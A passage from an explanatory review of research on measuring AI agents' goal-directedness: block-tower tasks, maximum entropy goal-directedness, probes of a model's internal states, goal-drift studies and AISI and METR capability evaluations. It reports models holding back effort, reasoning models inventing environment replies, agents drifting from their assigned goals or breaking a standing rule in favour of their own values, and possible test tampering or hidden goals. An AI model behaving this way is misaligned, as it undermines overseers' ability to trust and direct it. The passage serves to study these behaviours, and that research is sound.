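3. Pick the two blocks with the highest estimates, which here are the first and the third.
4. Record the true height of that tower, 17.4 cm. The best possible tower was 17.6 cm, so this draw loses 0.2 cm to measurement error.
5. Record the true height of a tower made from two randomly chosen blocks.

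Everitt and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. The averages from steps 1, 4 and 5 are, respectively, the system's actual return, the best return its abilities allow and the random return. All three use the same block heights, so an unusually tall set of blocks raises them together and has little effect on the result.

### Four tasks with blocks

The two-block tower task is called Information Gathering. In a second task, Cognitive Effort, the model learns the heights at the start and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. There are 3 ways to divide three blocks, 7 ways to divide four and 15 ways to divide five. A model could check every one if it made the effort.

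This task has three subtasks: list possible arrangements, work out the height of a given arrangement, and select the best from a set. To simulate full use of these abilities, the program generates as many random arrangements as the model listed and adds one of the model's recorded calculation errors to the height of each. It then takes the arrangement that looks best and moves as many blocks to the wrong tower as the model typically got wrong in the selection subtask.

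In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers move by move. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status message has a 20% chance of containing an irrelevant excerpt from Wikipedia. A further subtask tests whether the model can build an arrangement that the tester specifies. The Combined task is the same as Plan and Execute but hides the block heights, so the model needs all five abilities.

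Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newest included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The analysis leaves out runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, and models that failed to understand a task. It also leaves out reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

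### What the models did

Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap was too small to be certain.

The shortfall often came from taking too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking them. More measurements would have helped a lot, since averaging nine measurements of a 9 cm block reduces the standard error from 0.9 cm to 0.3 cm.

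Taking fewer measurements does not always mean low effort. In another run, the same model had to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks. It measured each block once, then measured only the two tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. It averaged 2.5 measurements per block, but measuring the short blocks again would have been a waste. The height of the tower is better evidence of effort than the number of measurements. Most models fell short by that standard too.

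Goal-directedness (GD) also did not always match task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built about as well as their subtask results predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their GD was lower. Ranking the models by score alone would not have shown that these two left more of their ability unused.

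The order of the models was roughly the same in all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness (GD) is partly a stable property of a model. They also compared the GD ranking with two measures that need no estimate of ability. In the falling-tower test, the agent has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses once it reaches a certain height, and the agent can either rebuild or give up. The tendency to rebuild matched the GD ranking except among the Gemini models, which were three of the eight tested. The median number of measurements in Height Estimation also matched, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean matched much less well because weaker models sometimes got stuck requesting the same measurement.

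Everitt and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the Information Gathering task with one of two prompts. One told it to "really go for it", and the other said its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first raised performance and the second lowered it, especially with five blocks, but even with the encouraging prompt, the model performed far below what its abilities allowed.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in five models of the GPT-4o generation, on a much wider range of tasks that included coding, summarising and creative writing. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced its effort and performance, as rated by another language model. Encouragement, promises of money and other motivating prompts had mixed effects that varied by model.

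No one seems to have published GD measurements of newer models, so the ranking is out of date and it is unclear whether current agents still fall short on such simple tasks.

### A drop in effort or a missing ability?

Long contexts can make language models less accurate, which might explain the results without any lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models estimated the height of block a, then block b, and so on, and built the towers at the end. The context was at least as long as in the ordinary version of the task, but the models usually did better, often about as well as when they did the subtasks separately. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long contexts in some settings. Context length alone therefore doesn't explain most of the drop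 in these models' performance. Having to decide for themselves when each subtask is finished seems to matter.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, report a similar drop in recent models, although they don't measure GD. They selected problems that a model had solved in all three attempts, put several of them in one prompt, and asked for all the answers. With ten problems from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, and other models' accuracy fell more.

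In the open models, where Li and colleagues could measure it, the reasoning spent on each problem shrank as the number of problems k grew. It was roughly proportional to k^m, with a median m of −0.54 across models and datasets. At k = 10, each problem gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone, even though the context window has plenty of room. Every problem loses about the same share, and those that need long reasoning fail most often.

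This could explain where the models in the block tasks fell short. Adding up a few heights takes little work, so a model can put in less effort and still get it right, but an estimate of a height from noisy measurements gets less accurate with every measurement the model skips. Everitt and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that models might be less "impatient" when a subtask comes at the end of a larger one, as building does.

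It is less clear whether to call this a lack of inclination. If a model could easily give each part of a task the effort it needs, an instruction to try hard should have restored most of the lost performance, but it didn't. Li and colleagues also compared three training stages of an open model, OLMo 3 7B. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, reduced the loss of accuracy but left the cut in reasoning about the same. Judging how much effort a subtask needs may be a separate ability that isn't tested by any single subtask.

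Evidence from biochemistry also suggests caution. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examines models that choose a series of experiments. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces and did explore, for example by choosing less common options. But their stated intention to explore didn't track how much information they gained, which the paper calls a gap between intention and ability. A tester who saw only the poor choice of experiments might have blamed a lack of effort.

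### What the subtasks can miss

GD depends on an accurate estimate of ability, and its weakest point is the assumption that the subtasks capture all the relevant abilities. An agent may be good at every part of a task and still be unable to put the parts together. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to convert chess positions from a compact notation into a diagram, to reason about the diagram, and to convert diagrams back. The model almost never got an exact match when it had to do all three in sequence, which it hadn't practised. A GD calculation based on those subtasks would attribute nearly all of this failure to a lack of goal-directedness.

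Everitt and colleagues looked for this problem in their logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to combine the steps. In three of the four tasks, they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best. So difficulty combining the steps probably explains little of the shortfall with blocks, but it could explain much more in a large software project, where a good part of the difficulty is deciding how to divide the work.

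The opposite error occurs when a model doesn't use its full ability even in the subtasks. An agent that held back equally on every task would look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues treat the number of measurements in Height Estimation as a sign of goal-directedness, but they also use the errors from that subtask to estimate ability. Suppose the agent from the three-block example stops measuring early even when height estimation is its only task, so that the simulation puts its best average tower at 15.9 cm instead of 16.1 cm. Its GD rises from 0.73 to 0.89 (0.8/0.9), although it builds the same towers.

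Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. They argue that otherwise every model would have been fully goal-directed, or context length would have explained the drop. This supports the claim that models put less effort into larger tasks, but doesn't show that they put maximum effort into small ones. A GD near 1 is therefore weaker evidence than a GD well below 1, provided the model understood how to combine the parts.

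GD also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, and that background goal competes with stacking blocks precisely. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly attributes agents' poor exploration of their surroundings to developers typically optimising them to complete tasks in few interactions. A model that stops after one measurement could be making full use of its abilities toward a goal that the tester didn't write.

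All four tasks use the same blocks. Everitt and colleagues say that showing goal-directedness is a robust property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

### Goal-directedness as predictability

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

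The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A tester then needs to know what behaviour to expect from a system with that utility function. Expecting perfect choices would be too strict, since an agent can pursue a goal clumsily. So MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of average utility that the agent could reach, and for each one they use the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single choice, these policies have the form

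probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the best choice every time. The tester picks the β that predicts the agent's behaviour best, and then calculates

MEG = average of [log₂(predicted probability of the action taken) − log₂(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible actions. If there are several choices in a row, the tester adds up their scores.

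In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. Suppose that it goes toward the cheese 90% of the time, and that cheese has a utility of +1 and no cheese −1. The best fit is β = ln 3, which predicts a move toward the cheese with probability 0.9. A random guess would give it 0.5. When the mouse goes the right way, the prediction gains log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits over the guess, and when it goes the wrong way, the prediction loses 2.32 bits. The average is

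0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits

A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the mouse succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural-logarithm units they use.

A bit is also a unit of evidence. Ten choices like these add up to 5.3 bits, which on average favours the cheese hypothesis over random movement by about 40 to 1. Longer tasks can score higher just because they contain more choices, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable.

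A predictable system can still score 0. A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. Assuming that it favours the cheese doesn't help predict where it goes, so its MEG for cheese is 0. The score is 0 for any outcome that the system can't affect. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, since β adjusts to compensate.

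### A policy that reliably does the opposite

Now suppose the mouse goes *away* from the cheese 90% of the time. Its MEG for a utility function that rewards cheese is again 0.53 bits, although the mouse hardly ever gets any. The set of policies includes ones that do worse than random, which have a negative β. With β = −ln 3, the model predicts the mouse's movements as well as it did before.

This apparent mistake makes sense if MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. The mouse has to detect the cheese as reliably to go the wrong way nine times out of ten as to find it nine times out of ten. Similarly, a student who gets nearly every true-or-false question wrong probably knows the answers.

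The result is still awkward for a measure of how much a system pursues a *given* goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random, which would give this mouse −0.53 bits, but their paper uses the unsigned version for simplicity. The problem disappears if the tester doesn't fix the goal in advance. MEG can then take the highest score over a class of utility functions, and if that class includes "avoid the cheese", it contains a correct description of this mouse.

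### Tests in a small grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent must travel from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff, and wind sometimes pushes it toward the drop. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each cliff square and loses 1 for every other square. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored about 55 bits with respect to these rewards (converted from natural units).

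Enlarging the goal area made it easier to reach and lowered the best policy's score to about 24 bits at three squares and 27 at four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal because many policies succeed. When the tester searched over a class of utility functions instead, the score stayed between about 46 and 51 bits. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the real goal did.

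Another experiment used agents that acted randomly some of the time. With random actions at 10% of steps, MEG for the actual rewards was only about 3.5 bits. This is probably because the model assigns much lower probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward than to small ones, whereas an agent that acts randomly makes both equally often, including steps off the cliff. The search over utility functions gave about 38 bits for the same agent. So a low MEG can also mean that an agent's mistakes don't follow the pattern the model assumes.

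### Comparing the two measures

Both measures can apply to a single two-way choice. In the table, GD uses the share of correct choices as the return, with 50% as the random baseline, and MEG is the unsigned version. All the agents are invented.

| Agent | Correct choices its abilities allow | Correct choices it makes | GD | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, uses all its ability | 90% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.53 bits |
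| More able, leaves some ability unused | 100% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| Weak, uses all its ability | 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.03 bits |
| Able, reliably does the opposite | 90% | 10% | −1.0 | 0.53 bits |

The first two agents behave identically, so MEG can't distinguish them. GD can, but only because the tester has separate evidence of their abilities, and the distinction will be wrong if that evidence is wrong.

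The weak agent has a GD of 1 but almost no MEG, because going the right way 60% of the time could easily be luck. MEG therefore mixes ability with inclination, as a task score does, and Everitt and colleagues criticise earlier measures of this kind for doing so. But the low score is useful to someone worried about what a system will bring about, because it reflects how little this agent affects the outcome, however fully it uses its abilities.

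An advantage of MEG is that the tester doesn't have to specify a goal or divide the task into subtasks. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. GD needs a specified return, so the tester would have to guess the direction to detect this. With MEG, the tester only has to name the variables the system might be trying to affect.

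The MEG score depends largely on which variables the tester chooses. Any deterministic policy has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal very little. For a coding agent, a better variable might be whether the tests pass. If the agent is pursuing a goal that depends on a variable the tester left out, its score may be misleadingly low.

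MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's. A tester can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome. But for the same reason, a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show whether that state is the agent's goal or only a step toward a later one.

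Measuring GD requires tasks with natural subtasks and many runs of each, which is feasible for language models. By contrast, measuring MEG requires running other policies in the same environment. MacDermott and colleagues, who tested MEG only in CliffWorld, warn that it may take too much computation when there are many possible states and actions. MEG can also change with the situation, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in the first move and then spend their time in different parts of the environment.

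Neither score depends on whether the agent used acceptable means, unless the tester builds that into the reward or the utility function. An agent can therefore have a GD of 1 whether it follows its instructions or breaks them to build a taller tower. *ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot study of 30 tasks, scores capability separately from staying within stated limits and reports that the two do not always go together.

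Both measures also rely on behaviour alone, so consistent failure could still come from lacking an ability the tester didn't think to check. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern and adds evidence from the model's internal states.

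## Evidence of goals in internal states and over long runs

Failure may show only that an agent lacks an ability, but success can also mislead a tester about the agent's goal. An agent that keeps succeeding may be pursuing something else that success helps it achieve. For example, an agent might repair `auth.ts` to make the tests pass, or to get the high rating that the developer gives when they pass. Agents with these two goals would act alike until a change to the tests raised the rating without fixing the code.

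Arghal, Chen and colleagues try to address both objections in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining a model's internal states as well as its actions. Other researchers follow agents over long runs to see whether a goal lasts when something in the context conflicts with it.

### How far behaviour determines a goal

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an agent in a new environment. Their main results rest on the generous assumptions that the agent always takes the action that is best according to its world model, that this model is correct about the effects of every action in the original environment, and that the observer knows what the agent is maximising.

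In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps half of these patients and B helps all of them. Each treatment helps a third of the other patients. Overall, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prescribes B.

Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. B worked better among the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, but the other 60% may differ in fitness or habits, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good. Depending on how many of them respond, A would help between 20% and 80% of all patients, and B between 40% and 100%. These ranges overlap, so the AI's world model could favour either treatment and still fit everything the observer has seen. If 90%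 of patients had had good blood pressure from the start, with the same success rates, the ranges would be 45–55% and 90–100%, and the observer could rule out A.

An agent's past behaviour therefore helps predict what it will do next, but mostly in environments that resemble the old one. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the predictions further. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any action. A record of decisions also cannot establish whether the AI's decisions are fair by its own world model, in the sense that a patient from another group would have had the same expected outcome.

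Prediction is even harder when the observer doesn't know the AI's goal. The AI might have learned to maximise its own measure of health instead of the one the observer records. Without some assumption about how the two measures are related, the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choices in a new environment. When the observer knows the goal, the AI could rate B at most 40 percentage points below A. That limit rises to 64 points if a good recorded outcome is at least 90% likely to be good on the AI's own measure, and to 100 points if there is no known link between the measures.

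This is compatible with the reset-button result, in which a tester recovers an agent's world model from its choices. That tester could set the agent many known goals, whereas the observer here watches the agent pursue only one.

### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more radical objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

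They argue that the same behavior can fit both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs toward cheese might be pursuing that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tester can tell some of these apart by swapping the cheese for other food, but more than one description will always fit. They also point out that the maximum entropy measure was built for a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

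They doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a mouse that searches for something yellow may be heading for cheese without representing cheese. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

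That experiment is weak evidence about agents because the networks only sorted points into categories, and the classifiers were given raw weights, not the computations a network performs on an input. The problem of description is more serious, but it does more to limit how precisely a tester can state a goal than to prevent useful predictions. A developer does not need a full account of an agent's goals to check whether it will tamper with tests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical heuristics, although they would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations.

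### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, which let researchers inspect its internal states. The model moves through square text grids, 7 to 15 cells a side, with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and its own position. At each step it receives the whole grid, reasons briefly and outputs a move up, down, left or right. Showing the whole grid removes the need for memory and exploration. In trials with hidden cells, even GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps and walked toward known dead ends. Such errors would have made it hard to tell poor ability from a weak goal.

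The researchers generated 300 grids, ran the model ten times on each, and compared its moves with those of an optimal policy, which always follows a shortest path. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 67% in full mazes.

They then changed the grids without changing the difficulty. They mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, turned its rows into columns, or swapped the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the size, the density of walls and the length of the shortest path. An agent that relied on a habit, such as moving right whenever possible, might succeed on a grid and fail on its mirror image. Across 300 pairs of grids, neither the success rate nor the accuracy changed significantly.

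This comparison could still miss an agent's habit of favouring one side. If the original grids have goals on the left as often as on the right, the agent would do better on some mirrored grids and worse on others, and the average difference would stay near zero.

### A key with no door

In a second set of tests, some grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent had to fetch the key first, and it reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

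The 75% figure is based on few moves, since about 97% of all moves in these runs were optimal. It is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because if the key lay on the opposite side from the goal, most wrong turns would lead toward it anyway. Another test offered two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would do so in half. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

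Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The model may also have taken some detours because it misapplied the prompt's instructions, which explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door.

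### Reading the model's internal states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. If it succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that fact.

The probe received the coordinates of one cell, plus activations from just before or just after the model's reasoning, and classified that cell as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produces a map. A probe with one hidden layer classified up to 76% of cells correctly, while a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, classified 39% correctly on grids of the same size. The maps were blurry, often marking several neighbouring cells as the goal and missing many walls. But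 the cell rated most likely to contain the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. Using the model's internal states from before it began reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because routes often repeat the same move and a probe could gain a lot just by repeating its first guess. Larger probes didn't consistently do better, which suggests that the probe wasn't simply solving the grid itself.

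| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each cell | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 42% correct | 66% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |

After reasoning, the next move was easier to decode, but the map and sequences of five or more moves were harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the grid and route toward the immediate choice.

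The maps can help show whether the model made a wrong move because it had a mistaken belief or because it wasn't pursuing the goal. If the model's map puts the goal one cell too far left, a wrong move on the real grid may be right on the map. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that many failures came from inaccurate representations. The share was only 37% in full mazes, where errors were most common. Some matches also happen by chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded maps.

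### Decodable information may have no effect

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can copy activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes, a method called activation patching.

Arghal and colleagues paired grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that the best action also differed. They copied activations between the paired runs one layer at a time, including at the tokens where the probes had worked. The model's action didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change the action, but only when they copied at the tokens that spell out the grid or at those just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where or how the model uses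 the goal's location.

The information may be spread over many layers, in which case changing one would have little effect. So the experiment doesn't rule out that the decoded map guides the moves, but there is no direct evidence that it does. The map includes the goal square because the prompt marks it with a letter G. The probes tested only whether the model encodes that square's location, not whether it prefers to reach it.

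### Goals under pressure

An agent may pursue its assigned goal at first and gradually stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), using a simulation where a model manages a stock portfolio. Its standing instructions tell it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, so an investment that serves one goal works against the other.

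As the quarters pass, the model receives messages that favour the other goal. An agent told to cut emissions might read that competitors are making more money, or get an email about a pension fund that needs better returns. The messages don't include an instruction to change goals, but if the agent starts to pursue the other goal, it sees news articles that praise the new strategy. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers commonly train for.

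The drift score compares the agent's behavior under pressure with the same model's behavior without it. If the model normally puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks but only 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The comparison removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. A second score measures inaction, meaning how much more of the portfolio the agent leaves in the wrong stocks under pressure than without it.

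All four models drifted over 30 quarters when the profit goal was stated plainly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Scores for the emissions goal were lower, at 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, the researchers told the agent to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters and then return to cutting emissions. Even with the emphatic instructions, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought more of the wrong stocks than in its baseline, but its inaction score reached 0.72 in the longest runs with added pressure. In general, the models were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. When the researchers asked the models for their current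 goal at the end, those that had drifted most were the most likely to describe a mixed or competing goal.

### Copying the pattern in the context

Arike and colleagues attribute much of this drift to pattern-matching. A long record of profitable purchases in the context makes another one more likely. They tested this against other explanations:

- **Distance from the instructions.** They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Drift mostly fell well below its original level, so length alone doesn't explain it.
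- **A complicated portfolio.** They kept the stocks but deleted the history. Drift no longer grew with the length of the earlier phase.
- **Copying.** They replaced the agent's earlier outputs with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of such examples, especially in models that had drifted more before.

The random-string evidence is only suggestive, as Arike and colleagues acknowledge, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. In addition, an agent that copies nonsense can't place an order, so it gets a high drift score without favouring either goal. The result from deleting the history is more convincing, because the same model with the same portfolio behaved differently once the record of its past actions was gone.

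*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and with stronger instructions. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, several continued the drift, although GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. In a longer version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

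The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the shorter contexts or the models' own values might also explain the difference.

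### Drift toward values from training

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), each coding agent worked through 12 requests under a standing rule, such as skipping a security check to make the code faster, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini at first followed the rule to skip the check, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. Copying can't easily explain how this drift started, because the earlier examples in the agent's context were of obedience. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, GPT-5 mini rarely broke it.

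Saebo and colleagues conclude that models drift more readily toward values they hold strongly, such as security and privacy. This is some evidence that training leaves lasting preferences in the weights that can outweigh a goal in the context. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, since it drifted away from privacy. However, the comments may not have been equally persuasive in both directions. Some cited legal requirements, which an agent might reasonably treat as newer and more authoritative than the rule.

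An agent may also drift from its goal without abandoning it completely. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off over many turns of conversation, and that reminders of the goal made drift settle at a lower level. Even a stable level of drift could be too high for a rule that the agent should never break.

### Inability and hidden goals

These experiments partly answer the objection that failure may only show inability. The drift scores subtract each model's ordinary mistakes, and several newer models bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, so they evidently could identify both. The decoded maps add evidence that some wrong moves in the grid came from an imprecise internal representation of it, although the patching results do not establish the cause.

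The objection that good behaviour may serve another goal is mostly unanswered. A model that headed for the goal square only to satisfy its evaluators would need the same map and the same route, so the probes would give the same results. The coding experiments exposed preferences that opposed the instructions, but only because the researchers had guessed which values to set against each other. Bellot and colleagues proved that testers can't predict what an agent will do in a new environment without assuming something about how its untested goal relates to the goal they can observe, and this limit still applies to any goal that nobody has thought to test.

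## Measuring which tasks an agent can complete

Testers don't need to know an agent's goals to find out which tasks it completes. But the results depend on how they built the test, and the same model can score very differently under different conditions.

An agent test consists of a task, an environment, a scaffold, a budget, a scorer and a human baseline. The budget limits the tokens, steps or time the agent can use. The scorer turns the outcome into a result, and the human baseline is the time skilled people take to do the same task.

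### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tests agents on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The agent starts with access to the network and has to take full control of it within a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and counts how many the agent completes.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this Anthropic model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Its other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

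Counting steps lets evaluators measure progress before any model finishes. AISI's earlier paper on the same network, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports that with 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), although both would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure.

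The steps are not equally long, though. The best run in the earlier paper completed 22 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, so the human baseline is uncertain too.

Stages can also help explain a failure. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office network, so AISI concluded that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance,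 but the older version had never completed Cooling Tower.

Neither network has active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### From human working time to a time horizon

It is hard to compare 22 steps of a network attack with 60 repaired bugs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at the non-profit METR, proposed human working time as a common unit. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

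METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in 2 hours and another in 8, the task's length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

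Next, each agent attempts each task several times, and METR records whether it passed. A curve then relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

This is the S-shaped curve from psychological testing again, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the agent's actual record most likely. When t = h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives

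80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has weight 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

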